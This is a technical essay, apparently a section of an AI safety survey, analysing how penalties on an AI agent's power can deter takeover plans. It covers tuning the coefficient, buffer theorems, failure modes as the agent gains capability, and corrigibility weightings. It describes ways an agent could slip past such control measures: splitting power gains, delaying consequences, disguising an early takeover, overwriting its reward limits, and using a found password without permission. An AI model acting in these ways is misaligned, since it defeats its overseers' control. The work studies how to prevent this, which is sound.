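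In the shutdown model, r and p must be the agent's own estimates. If people intend a 1% risk of shutdown at each step but the agent believes the risk is 10%, C* at γ = 0.99 is about 90 instead of 49. Designers who don't know what the agent believes can assume that shutdown is certain, which gives a C* of 98. Here, that overestimates C* by at most a factor of two. Not knowing γ is a bigger problem because C* grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

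Designers could check directly whether the agent would gain from a takeover. Saklakov points out that this requires solving the agent's planning problem both with and without the option of taking control, which can be computationally intractable for a large system. Using a sufficient threshold such as B/κ avoids that calculation, but only if the designers can justify a lower limit on κ some other way.

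## The gap between useful and catastrophic plans

A high enough λ deters any takeover that brings a measurable gain in power, but the agent may then do nothing. To get useful work, designers need a λ high enough to deter a takeover but low enough to permit a useful plan. The obvious way to look for one is to start with a very high λ and lower it gradually until the agent helps.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe this procedure for their penalty on changes in the world, where μ has the role of λ. They doubt that it is safe, because designers have little idea what the right μ is and so don't know how fast to approach it. Designers might lower μ for a million steps while the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip the safe settings entirely.

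Three invented plans are enough to reproduce this.

| Plan | Reward | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 0.7 | 1 |
| Takeover | 1.0 | 10 |

The useful plan is best when λ is between 0.033 and 0.7. If designers start at λ = 1,000,000 and subtract 1 each time, λ is 1 after 999,999 steps and the agent is still idle. The next step brings λ to 0, and the agent takes over. If they halve λ each time instead, they reach 0.48 after 21 steps, and the agent does useful work. Designers can therefore avoid skipping the usable range if they know the ratio of its upper end to its lower end.

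Starting with a high penalty also assumes that an idle agent is harmless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a highway, which would probably crash if it did nothing. For such tasks, designers need a different reference action they know is safe, and finding one can take a lot of expert effort.

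### When no setting works

Armstrong and Levinstein's more serious objection is that there may be no safe μ. People might report and discuss anything the AI does, however modest, and the discussion might affect economic policy or the later development of AI. If the AI can predict such effects, even its most harmless useful action counts as a large change, so it must either do nothing or have a large impact.

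Lindner and colleagues find the same problem wherever the environment is very sensitive to ordinary actions. A robot that crosses a room disturbs the air, which changes the weather months later. If the penalty counts such differences, it is large for every action, and the agent acts only when λ is very small. But the penalty may then be too weak to deter real damage. They add that sensitivity matters less for unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, because an agent can do most jobs without them.

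Suppose that every action in the example above adds the same background amount to measured power. A background of 5 raises the useful plan's power to 6 and the takeover's to 15. The useful plan now beats doing nothing only when λ is below 0.117. The takeover still beats the useful plan when λ is below 0.033, because the background adds equally to both plans and cancels. The ratio between the top and bottom of the usable range therefore falls from 21 to 3.5. With a background of 20, both thresholds are 0.033 and the range disappears.

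Better prediction makes this problem worse, because a better forecaster sees more of the consequences of a harmless act and so incurs a larger penalty for it. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI that can't predict some detail of the world will give it nearly the same probability whether or not the AI was turned on, so the detail adds little to the penalty. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend weakening the agent's predictions, since the agent needs them to avoid side effects.

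A penalty on power should be less vulnerable to this than a penalty on change in general, because different weather in Dhaka rarely affects what an agent could attain. It is still vulnerable to people's reactions, as the critic of the paperclip unit pointed out.

The range can also vanish when the measurement is sound, as in the example from Ramirez and colleagues where every coefficient leads to one extreme or the other. In terms of reward and power, the options form a smooth curve on which a power of 0.6 brings a reward of 0.2, a power of 0.8 brings 0.4, and a power of 1 brings 1. Lowering λ in smaller steps can't help there. Ramirez and colleagues add that checking for this in advance would require knowing the trade-off curve around the desired limit, and finding that curve means solving the problem with the limit in place.

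Armstrong and Levinstein's own proposal is to keep μ high and exempt the effect people want. Designers can often describe that effect even though they can't list every bad one. In one example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device makes the choice if the AI is off. The penalty compares only worlds in which the chosen stock goes on to beat all the others, so the AI is penalized for other changes it causes but not for choosing well. In a cruder version, designers exempt the AI's whole message, which Armstrong and Levinstein warn can then be very dangerous.

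### The buffer

TurnTrout responds to the worry about jumps with a condition that rules them out. Suppose useful plans become best by the time λ has fallen to some value. The plans are α-buffered if no catastrophic plan can become best until λ has fallen by a further factor of at least 1 + α. With a 1-buffer, designers can halve λ after useful plans appear, and with a 2-buffer they can divide it by three.

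Proving that a buffer exists doesn't take a full list of plans. It takes four numbers, provided that rewards for whole plans lie between 0 and 1 and that doing nothing has a power of zero:

- u_top, the reward of the best acceptable plan
- u_low, the lowest reward the designers would accept
- p_useful, the most power that an acceptable plan needs
- p_cat, the least power that any catastrophic plan needs

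The best acceptable plan has a net score of at least u_top − λp_useful. A plan that earns u_low or less can't score more than u_low, even if it needs no power. The agent therefore chooses something better than u_low once λ is below

(u_top − u_low) / p_useful

A catastrophic plan scores at most 1 − λp_cat, and doing nothing scores at least 0. So no catastrophic plan can be best while λ is above

1 / p_cat

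Dividing the first of these values by the second gives TurnTrout's simplified criterion:

(p_cat / p_useful) × (u_top − u_low) ≥ 1 + α

In the post's example, every catastrophe needs at least 10 times as much power as the acceptable plans, and the rewards of the best and worst acceptable plans differ by 0.3. The left-hand side is 3, which guarantees a 2-buffer. If p_useful is 1, the agent is certain to be useful once λ is below 0.3, and a takeover is impossible until λ is below 0.1.

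### A tighter bound

The simplified criterion relies on an average ratio, because it compares the catastrophe with doing nothing. TurnTrout's refined theorem uses a marginal ratio instead, comparing the catastrophe with the worst acceptable plan. The catastrophe then adds at most 1 − u_low of reward and at least p_cat − p_useful of power, so the criterion becomes

((p_cat − p_useful) / p_useful) × (u_top − u_low) / (1 − u_low) ≥ 1 + α

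The post applies this to the same example, with a reward of 0.4 for the worst acceptable plan, and reports a 4.5-buffer. But the left-hand side, which equals 1 + α, is 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5, so the theorem gives a 3.5-buffer. The post seems to omit the step of subtracting 1, which it includes in a later exercise. The error makes no practical difference, since TurnTrout considers even a 2-buffer more than enough.

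The same four numbers support a stronger result, because the best acceptable plan is also available and a catastrophic plan has to score higher than it too. Replacing 1 − u_low with 1 − u_top gives 9 × 0.3/0.3 = 9.

| Plan the catastrophe has to beat | Useful by λ = | Catastrophe ruled out down to λ = | Ratio | Buffer (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Worst acceptable plan | 0.3 | 0.067 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
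| Best acceptable plan | 0.3 | 0.033 | 9 | 8 |

All three rows describe the same agent and differ only in the strength of the proof. Comparing with the best acceptable plan is also more reliable than the refined theorem, which can do slightly worse than the simplified criterion when u_low is close to zero. For example, with acceptable rewards from 0.05 to 0.35, the simplified criterion still gives a ratio of 3, while the refined theorem gives 2.8 and comparing with the best acceptable plan gives 4.2.

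### Where to start and how far to step

A buffer is a ratio, so it doesn't show where the usable range of λ lies. To illustrate this, TurnTrout gives an exercise in which a team has proved that its plans are 1-buffered and intends to start with a coefficient of 1, then relax it modestly until the results are good. The reader has to find what might go wrong. The answer is that nobody has shown that 1 is a safe place to start.

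Suppose the useful plan becomes best at λ = 0.02 and the takeover at λ = 0.01. Starting at λ = 1 is safe. But if the team measures power in units 10,000 times as large, these thresholds rise to 200 and 100, and an agent that starts at λ = 1 takes over immediately, even though the plans are still 1-buffered.

TurnTrout therefore suggests setting both the starting value and the step to the impact of some trivial action, such as making one paperclip. As with the budget N, the designers would raise 1/λ by one paperclip's worth at a time. No step more than doubles the allowance, so a 1-buffer is exactly enough to stop the designers from skipping the usable range. But the starting value is safe only if one paperclip's worth is less than the smallest allowance at which a catastrophic plan could be best.

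Designers who know all four numbers on a common scale don't need to search. They can set λ just below (u_top − u_low)/p_useful, which is 0.3 in the example, and TurnTrout presents this as a way to get a reasonable plan on the first try. A gradual search is for designers who know roughly the ratio of the power a catastrophe needs to the power a useful plan needs, but not the size of either in their units. If they don't know the ratio either, starting with a high λ and lowering it slowly doesn't guarantee that they will avoid a catastrophic plan.

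They also have to recognize a useful plan and then stop lowering λ. If the ratio is 3 and λ halves at each step, the agent might first become useful at λ = 0.16. Halving λ again in the hope of better results would bring it to 0.08, below the 0.1 at which the simplified criterion stops ruling out a takeover. Ramirez and colleagues warn that lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas other people can see and contest an increase in a stated limit.

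Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, raise a problem that no step size can solve. The agent may foresee long-term effects of its plan that the designers don't, so the designers may think λ is still in the safe range when it has already left it. If the first year of a takeover looks like good factory management, the designers will stop lowering λ at what seems to be the first useful plan, and the agent will carry on with the takeover. The buffer theorem rules this out only if its numbers are right, and the designers can't check them by watching the agent. Naiff and Goel consider it an open problem how to keep an agent within bounds with such a penalty, even one that measures impact correctly.

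### How much more power a catastrophe needs

The theorem reduces the worry about jumps to a few claims about plans. The most demanding claim is that every catastrophic plan has much higher measured power than the useful ones. The proof uses only one useful plan, the one that earns u_top, so designers can pick a plan they understand well and estimate its power. p_cat is harder to estimate because, like κ in the earlier bound, it depends on plans that nobody has thought of.

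In the example, the strongest version of the bound gives a ratio of 9 when p_cat is 10. If the designers had overlooked a catastrophe with a power of 3, the true ratio would be only 2, and if its power were 1.5, there would be no guarantee. TurnTrout accepts that any argument about the power ratio will be informal, but he claims that designers would at least be reasoning about the right quantity, instead of telling themselves that the penalty is "probably severe enough".

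Some tasks may not allow a large ratio between the scores of catastrophic and useful plans under any measure. If the task requires a lot of power, as defending people against other AI systems might, both kinds of plan will get similar scores.

### How much reward is left for a takeover

The buffer also depends on how much of the maximum reward useful plans can earn. In Turner's example, useful plans have a 40% chance of earning 95% of the maximum, so their expected reward is 0.38. If the designers accept anything better than nothing, u_low is 0, and the simplified criterion gives a 1-buffer when a catastrophe needs about 5.3 times as much power as the useful plan. If useful plans earn only 0.02, because the maximum reward is for 50 factories and people want one, a 1-buffer requires that a catastrophe need 100 times as much power.

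Designers with stricter standards get a smaller buffer. If they reject any plan that earns less than 0.6, and the best acceptable plan earns 0.7, the spread is only 0.1. A power ratio of 10 then no longer guarantees anything under the simplified criterion, because λ has to be lower before the agent is certain to prefer the 0.7 plan to a less powerful one that earns 0.6. Comparing the catastrophe with the best acceptable plan still gives a ratio of 3, or a 2-buffer.

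The formulas also explain why Armstrong and Levinstein want a task whose maximum reward is easy to approach. Suppose the acceptable plans earn between 0.65 and 0.95, instead of 0.4 and 0.7. The spread is still 0.3 and the power ratio is still 10, but a takeover can now earn at most 0.05 more than the best acceptable plan, so the ratio rises from 9 to 54. A request for a hundred paperclips has this structure if the agent can almost certainly make them with the equipment it has, because a takeover would make success only slightly more certain.

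The argument fails without a cap on utility. Donald Hobson, a commenter on TurnTrout's post, imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which probably involves taking over the universe. Deterring it would take a λ of about 10⁹⁵⁰, which would also rule out any useful plan with ordinary utility and impact. TurnTrout answered that utility lies between 0 and 1. At a utility of 1, the same plan would beat doing nothing only if λ were below 10⁻⁵⁰.

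Hobson preferred a hard limit on impact. TurnTrout agreed that a limit makes the buffer simpler, because the buffer then depends only on power. If the first useful plan appears at a limit of 1 and the first catastrophe at a limit of 10, the plans are 9-buffered whatever the rewards are. He still favored the penalty, partly because it tends to widen the gap between useful and catastrophic plans. It does so for the three plans at the start of this section, where the penalty gives a ratio of 21 and the limit gives 10, but not when power brings increasing returns. On the curve from Ramirez and colleagues, a limit of 0.6 would hold the agent to a power of 0.6, but no penalty coefficient would.

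### Idle or maximize

Critics of power penalties have often predicted that the agent will either do nothing or simply maximize its task reward, depending on λ. Krakovna made this objection to the own-reward penalty, and a reader of Turner's later posts made a similar one about penalties on power in general. That reader expected an AI that makes paperclips to make very few, because making many would have a large impact, which the penalty would prevent.

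The simplified criterion can be used to work out when the prediction is right. Suppose measured power is proportional to reward, and the takeover earns the maximum of 1. A useful plan that earns u_top then needs u_top times as much power as the takeover, so the power ratio is 1/u_top. The left-hand side of the criterion becomes

(u_top − u_low) / u_top

This is never more than 1, so it can't guarantee any buffer. The agent switches directly from idling to taking over, as the factory robot did under the own-reward penalty.

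A gap exists if power rises faster than reward. For example, if power grows with the square of reward, a plan that earns half the maximum needs only a quarter of the power a takeover needs. If anything above zero counts as useful, the ratio is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is a 1-buffer. The disagreement is therefore about whether the last part of the reward takes disproportionately more power than the first. Turner thinks it does, for the same reason he changed the unit in equation 4.

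He also told the reader that the penalty discourages plans without forbidding any, and that designers keep lowering its strength, λ, until the agent's plans are reasonable. He saw no reason why building a few paperclip factories should count as a large impact, since it wouldn't be one in real life. He expected designers to reach reasonable plans before λ was low enough for the agent to seek power, but acknowledged that he had assumed this in his idealized version of the method.

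Turner thought that agents with such a penalty would be competitive at jobs of limited scope, such as construction, putting apples on plates and perhaps answering questions, but uncompetitive at many others. He expected the loss of performance to be large enough that competition would push developers to allow more impact than they should.

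## Whether a fixed coefficient can hold as rewards and abilities grow

A buffer between useful and catastrophic plans describes one agent at one time. The agent may later learn more, run on faster hardware or get access to new tools, while λ stays where the designers put it. A short argument suggests that λ will then tend to become too low:

1. To rule out takeovers by comparison with the reference action, λ has to exceed the largest ratio of extra reward to extra power among the agent's catastrophic plans.
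2. A more capable agent has all its old plans and some new ones.
3. Adding plans to a list can't lower the largest ratio on it.

If the measure of power stays the same, the λ that designers need can therefore stay level or rise, but it can't fall.

### Testing the premises

The λ in step 1 is high enough to be safe, but a lower one may be too. In the four-plan example, step 1 gives 0.05, while the true threshold is 0.0125. New acceptable plans can lower that threshold. The argument therefore shows that one kind of guarantee gets harder to give, but it doesn't show that takeovers get harder to deter.

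Step 2 is mostly right, but plans that were once open to an agent can stop working. People may fix the security hole that a takeover relied on, or a rival system may get to the same resources first. The agent also values a plan only by the reward it expects from it. A weak agent may overrate its chances of taking over, while a better forecaster may see that the attempt would fail. Designers can't rely on better forecasting to discourage takeovers, since it also makes the agent more likely to find one that would work.

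Greater ability also strengthens the case for expecting an agent to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by any suitable notion of power, so a general tendency to seek power predicts little about what the agent will do. The tendency predicts more for agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and more capable agents are more likely to have that chance.

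The condition that the measure stays the same is the most doubtful part. Attainable utility depends on what the agent can do, so an agent that can get more out of a takeover may also measure it as a larger gain in power. Suppose the takeover's reward and power both grow 12-fold, to 12 and 240. The takeover then becomes best only when λ falls below 0.0475, and the agent is still useful up to 0.6. However large the common factor, the threshold never reaches 0.05. Growth of this kind is a problem only if the takeover's reward outruns its measured power. (The unit may drift as well, which can help or hurt.)

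### More reward, or less measured power

In the next table, only the takeover differs from the four-plan example. The useful plan still has a reward of 0.6 and a power of 1, so the agent does something useful only if λ is below 0.6.

| Takeover's reward | Takeover's power | Takeover is best below λ = | Top of usable range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0125 | 48 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.074 | 8.1 |
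| 6 | 20 | 0.28 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.033 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 1 |

At a reward of 12, the takeover brings 0.6 units of reward per unit of power, the same as the useful plan, so no usable range of coefficients remains. As the coefficient is lowered, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to taking over. The same happens if the reward stays at 1 and the measured power falls to 1.67. Each of these is a 12-fold change, but smaller changes can combine to the same effect, as with a reward of 3 and a power of 5.

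Correcting for only one of these changes isn't safe. In a small test world, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that penalties based on only D or only C, the two quantities in their formula, sometimes left the best policy unsafe.

A fixed λ can fail long before the usable range closes. At λ = 0.1, the useful plan has a net score of 0.5, so the agent chooses the takeover once its reward exceeds 2.5 or its power drops below 5. At λ = 0.5, the agent chooses it only if its reward exceeds 10.1 or its power drops below 1.8. Designers who expect the agent to improve should therefore keep λ near the top of the usable range, instead of lowering it until the results look good. This rules out the ambitious plan, which the agent chooses only when λ is below 0.067. At λ = 0.06, a takeover with a reward of 1.76 would already be the best plan.

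A fall in the measured power of catastrophic plans is harder to guard against than a rise in their reward. Designers can limit how much reward any plan earns, but their measure can't distinguish a catastrophic plan with low measured power from a harmless one. If an agent becomes more capable while the measure stays the same, it has more ways to find catastrophic plans that the measure misses.

### Longer planning horizons

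An agent may also start to plan further ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines this for systems that can influence what people want. If teaching or manipulating somebody takes N steps, a system that optimizes over fewer than N steps can't learn to do it. A longer horizon makes this possible and gives the benefits more time to outweigh the drawbacks. But the paper also cites earlier work in which a longer horizon removed certain incentives to influence people.

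How much this raises the required λ depends on how the penalty treats time. In the shutdown model, the required λ rose modestly when the designers compared a takeover with never taking over, but rose a lot when they compared it with waiting one step.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows that when γ reaches 1, an agent that can stay where it is can't expect any action to increase its power. Suppose a takeover takes 50 steps, and the agent earns 0.1 per step during the takeover and 1 per step afterwards. The table gives the average reward per step, weighted by the discount factor.

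| γ | Average reward the takeover adds, compared with never taking over | Rise in attainable average reward from before the takeover to after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.044 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.0045 |

Fifty steps of preparation hardly matter to a patient agent, so its attainable utility already includes nearly all of the takeover's reward. As the agent becomes more patient, the benefit of the takeover increases while the measured gain in power goes to zero.

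Delay causes a separate problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses C at every step. An unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, and until then the agent might earn the maximum reward, r_max. A safe action guarantees at least r_min per step forever. The unsafe action is worse if

r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min

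which gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses an equivalent condition for agents that learn from recorded data. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 if the harm shows within 10 steps, 1.7 if it takes 100 and 151 if it takes 500. A fixed penalty could therefore quickly become too small for an agent that learns to delay the consequences of its actions. A more patient agent gives more weight to late penalties, so at γ = 0.999 a delay of 500 steps requires a C of only 0.65. A power penalty has this problem only if the agent can collect the reward well before its measured power rises.

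### Capping the reward

Capping utility at 1 makes Donald Hobson's imaginary plan, which has an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, one of the easiest to deter. A catastrophe with a measured power of 0.5 is much more dangerous, because deterring it can take a λ of 2.

With this cap, the bound B/κ becomes 1/κ, where κ is the smallest measured power of any catastrophic plan, so growing rewards can no longer raise the bound. A λ above 1/κ remains high enough however capable the agent becomes, provided it never finds a catastrophic plan with measured power below κ. In the four-plan example, if κ stays at 20, any λ between 0.05 and 0.6 would remain safe and useful.

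*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* proves a similar result for a flat penalty c on forbidden actions. If the agent can value its actions anywhere from −M to M, it is certain to choose a permitted action only when c is greater than 2M. If the values have no limit, no finite c is enough. In one example, an agent earns 3 for bringing someone water and can do its own task instead. The penalty for neglecting the person stops working once the agent's task is worth more than 3 plus the penalty, so penalties of 1, 10 and 1,000 fail above 4, 13 and 1,003.

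A cap on the reward per step still lets a plan's total reward grow with the horizon. If each step gives at most 1, the discounted total can reach 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. To prevent this growth, which the per-step cap was meant to stop, designers have to cap the total reward for the whole plan.

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a limit on the reward and none on the penalty, but one of their own measures can't exceed 1. It looks at every possible combination of the facts on their list and takes the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any one combination. An upper limit on the penalty is fine as long as λκ exceeds the largest possible reward. But this measure could be tiny even after a takeover, because with billions of facts, every combination may be extremely improbable. If none has a probability above one in a billion, the measure can't exceed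 one in a billion either, and μ would have to be about a billion to deter a takeover worth 1. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of this measure might also work, and a version that added up the differences would avoid this problem.

### Penalties that rise faster than power

Designers could penalize the square of power instead of power itself, so that a takeover incurs a much larger penalty relative to modest plans. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested several nonlinear functions in small grid worlds. One left task reward unchanged and squared any violation of a safety objective. Another took the logarithm of gains and let losses grow exponentially.

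The table shows what these penalties would do in the four-plan example if task reward stayed as it is.

| Penalty for power p | Takeover's reward at which the range closes (power 20) | Takeover's power at which it closes (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|
| λp | 12 | 1.67 |
| λp² | 240 | 1.29 |
| λ(eᵖ − 1) | 170 million | 1.35 |

With a steeper penalty, the takeover's reward can grow much more before the agent prefers the takeover to the useful plan. Steeper penalties help little if the takeover's measured power falls, because a takeover with about the same measured power as the useful plan gets about the same penalty under any of these functions.

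Taking the logarithm of the reward helps further. The natural logarithm of Hobson's 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 2,303, which a penalty with a modest λ could outweigh even without a cap.

Steep penalties have their own weakness because they penalize small violations only lightly. Smith and colleagues describe a case where an agent does better overall by slightly violating a safety objective for a large gain on its task. If the penalty applies at each step, the agent can also reduce the total penalty by splitting one large gain in power into many small ones. Without discounting, a squared penalty is 400λ for gaining 20 units at once, but totals 20λ for gaining them one unit at a time and 2λ for gaining them a tenth of a unit at a time. A proportional penalty totals 20λ in every case.

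Designers could remove the benefit of splitting a power gain into smaller steps by squaring the total power gained since some starting date. But they would lose the fresh comparison at every step, which keeps the agent from being penalized for changes it didn't cause.

A penalty with a free allowance is a better candidate. The agent incurs nothing up to a power of d and λ for every unit above it:

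u − λ × max(p − d, 0)

With d = 4 in the four-plan example, the agent chooses the ambitious plan at any λ above 0.0125. λ has no upper limit because the acceptable plans never incur the penalty. If the takeover's reward rose to a million, λ would have to exceed 62,500, and designers could have chosen such a value from the start without making the agent idle. The penalty's sharp corner at d matters because smooth penalties typically can't enforce a limit exactly with a finite coefficient. *CSPO* adds that even penalties with a corner can do this only under further conditions.

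*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies a penalty of this shape to the training of language models and derives a fixed λ for it. If the expected reward is between 0 and R_max, a λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the expected cost no more than ε above its limit. This formula does not depend on how capable the model is. The bound holds because a policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would have a negative net score, while a policy within the limit scores at least 0. With R_max = 1, a λ of 100 keeps the excess within 0.01.

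But the formula covers only the average measured cost, so a disaster with a cost of 10 that happened in one run out of a thousand would add only 0.01. For a power penalty, the allowance also has to be set at the right level. If the agent finds a takeover with a measured power of 1.67, an allowance of 4 leaves it unpenalized, and no value of λ deters it.

### Giving safety strict priority

Designers could also refuse to trade safety against task reward by giving safety lexicographic priority. The agent then compares plans on safety first and uses task reward only to break ties, so no increase in task reward can make it choose a less safe plan.

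Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds such an ordering out of ordinary weights. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order:

- U₁ is 1 if the agent waits for human approval and −1 if it acts without it or shuts itself off.
- U₂ falls below 0 if the agent changes people's ability to switch it off.
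- U₃ is 1 if everything the agent tells people is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ is an AUP penalty between −1 and 0.
- U₅ is the task reward, which lies between −B and B.

In the single-step version, the agent always defers, tells the truth and keeps its impact at zero if

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|) × α₅

The second condition shows where these gaps come from. A lie lowers U₃ by 2, which lowers the agent's total utility by 2α₃. It could raise U₄ by at most 1 and U₅ by at most 2B, which would add at most α₄ + 2Bα₅. Requiring the loss to exceed this maximum gain, then dividing by 2, gives the condition.

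In the third condition, |c_min| acts as the smallest impact that counts as a violation. The ratio α₄/α₅ is the amount of task reward the agent would give up to avoid one unit of impact, so it equals λ. The condition becomes λ > 2B/|c_min|, the same bound as B/κ, with 2B as the largest possible gain in task reward. Strict priority built from finite weights is therefore a fixed coefficient with a very high value, and it still depends on the largest possible gain in task reward and the smallest impact that counts as a violation.

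This is why the terms need limits. With B = 1 and |c_min| = 0.1, weights of 35, 30, 22, 21 and 1 meet all three conditions. If B rises to 10, α₄ has to exceed 200, and the old weights no longer give priority to low impact. If task reward had no limit, no finite weights would work. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Nayebi's proof that an ordinary single reward can't guarantee corrigibility includes an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. An agent that learned to do this would exceed the limit its weights depended on.

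Other constructions avoid the need for limited reward. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* squeezes the agent's own value t for each action into the range from 0 to 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), then adds 1 if the action is permitted. Every permitted action therefore scores above 1 and every forbidden action below 1, whatever t is. Multiplying a harmful action's value by a small factor can fail when the reward is large enough. In the water example, a factor of 0.01 fails once the action brings a single reward above 3,391. But the squeezing method needs a correct list of permitted actions, so it can't help with a new catastrophe that the measure of power wrongly classes as permitted.

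### What strict priority costs

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such priorities from axioms of rational choice. Under them, the agent prefers an infinitesimal improvement in its first objective to a large improvement in its second. In the paper's example, the agent gives up a high reward for slightly more safety, and pursues reward only where both directions are equally safe.

Almost every useful action changes an agent's power a little, so plans will rarely tie exactly on power. In the four-plan example, the smallest power of any active plan is 1 and rewards differ by at most 1, so strict priority for low power requires a λ above 1, but the agent is useful only when λ is below 0.6. Under strict priority, the agent would always do nothing, however good the useful plan was. *RLVP* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which agents were trained with a penalty and no reward for the outcome.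 They avoided the penalty without doing the task, and the success rate fell to zero in every run.

Priority suits requirements that the agent either meets or doesn't. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving shutdown instructions priority over any task. Obeying such an instruction differs from ignoring it by a clear amount, so tiny violations aren't a concern. But power comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is too much.

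Nayebi offers two adjustments for cases where |c_min| is small. The first rounds every impact up to the next multiple of ε. If ε is 0.1, an impact of 0.001 counts as 0.1, and the required λ drops from 2,000 to 20 when B = 1. This makes the weights manageable but still forbids the smallest impact. The second ignores impact up to a margin τ, so the agent can have some impact without penalty. This is the same as the free allowance, and designers still have to know how large to make it. Smith and colleagues also mention a threshold method, which satisfies safety up to a set level before considering performance, but they warn that the right level may be impossible to specify in advance.

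The guarantee also weakens quickly when the agent plans ahead. Nayebi's theorem for several steps requires the safety margins to exceed

2B_max × γ/(1 − γ)

where B_max is the sum of the four safety weights plus Bα₅. The margin for low impact can't exceed α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest safety weight, B_max is more than 4α₄. The condition can hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, so γ has to be below 1/9. A reward two steps away is then worth barely 1% of its full value. The theorem says nothing about an agent that can plan a takeover, although its weights might still deter one.

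### Better plans that need little power

However, a more capable agent should also get better at harmless work. Suppose it finds a plan with a reward of 0.9 and a power of 1, when its best plan at that power used to earn 0.6. With the original takeover, the usable range of λ widens at both ends, to between 0.0053 and 0.9. With the takeover worth 12, which had left no usable λ, values between 0.584 and 0.9 now work. Designers can set a higher λ because the agent no longer needs much power to do well.

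Overman and Bayati found a case where a strict penalty did little to reduce reward. A language model played *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure from a benchmark that labels unethical choices, while weaker models scored its options. Without a penalty, it committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a penalty aimed at a rate of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same, at 55.5. Options that earned high rewards in that game were often also ethical. On a set of programming problems, the penalty reduced performance much more. The share solved fell from 29% to between 13% and 20%, depending on how strict the target was. The effect of a penalty on performance evidently depends on the task, and neither experiment followed one agent as its abilities grew.

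Some tasks will never have a good low-power plan, however clever the agent. An agent that learns to use less power may also do so in all its plans. If every plan in the four-plan example came to need a tenth of the power, the effect would be the same as measuring power in units 10 times as large. The usable range would then run from 0.125 to 6, with the top still 48 times the bottom. A λ of 0.1 would now lead to a takeover, but if designers could raise λ to 1, the agent would be useful again.

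## Adjusting the coefficient from observed outcomes

Designers who can't work out a safe λ in advance can start with a guess and adjust it as they see what the agent does. They raise λ after a harmful outcome and lower it a little after each harmless one. This doesn't require listing plans or estimating their power, and designers can keep adjusting λ as the agent's abilities or surroundings change.

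At each step, the agent takes the best action at the current λ. The designers then observe a loss between 0, for no harm, and 1. They subtract α, the average loss they are willing to accept, multiply by a step size η and add the result to λ:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Overman and Bayati use this rule to set the penalty on their agent. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023). They call it a conformal controller, after a family of statistical methods that work without assumptions about how the data arise.

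### A sequence worked by hand

Suppose an agent faces the same choice at every step. It can wait for somebody to give it access to a database, which is the reference action, or it can use a password it has found. Using the password brings 0.3 more reward and a power gain of 1, so the agent does it whenever λ is below 0.3. The designers count each use as a loss of 1 and then restore the original situation. They set α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, so λ falls by 0.01 when the agent waits and rises by 0.09 when it uses the password.

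| Step | λ | Agent's choice | Loss | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | Waits | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | Waits | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | Waits (tie) | 0 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.29 | Uses the password | 1 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.38 | Waits | 0 | 0.37 |
| … | … | Waits | 0 | … |
| 13 | 0.30 | Waits | 0 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.29 | Uses the password | 1 | 0.38 |

From step 4 on, the agent misuses the password once every ten steps, which is the 10% rate the designers said they would accept. Any λ of 0.3 or more would have prevented every incident, but λ keeps falling until the agent misuses the password again, then jumps up and starts falling again. For small harms that people can repair, this is a reasonable way to find out how much freedom an agent can have.

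### The same rule in constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost, such as the number of collisions, at or below a limit d. A Lagrange multiplier λ puts a price on the cost, and the usual procedure updates it after each batch of training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The cost corresponds to the loss, and d to α. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the agent breaks the limit if λ reacts too slowly, and becomes too cautious if λ reacts too strongly.

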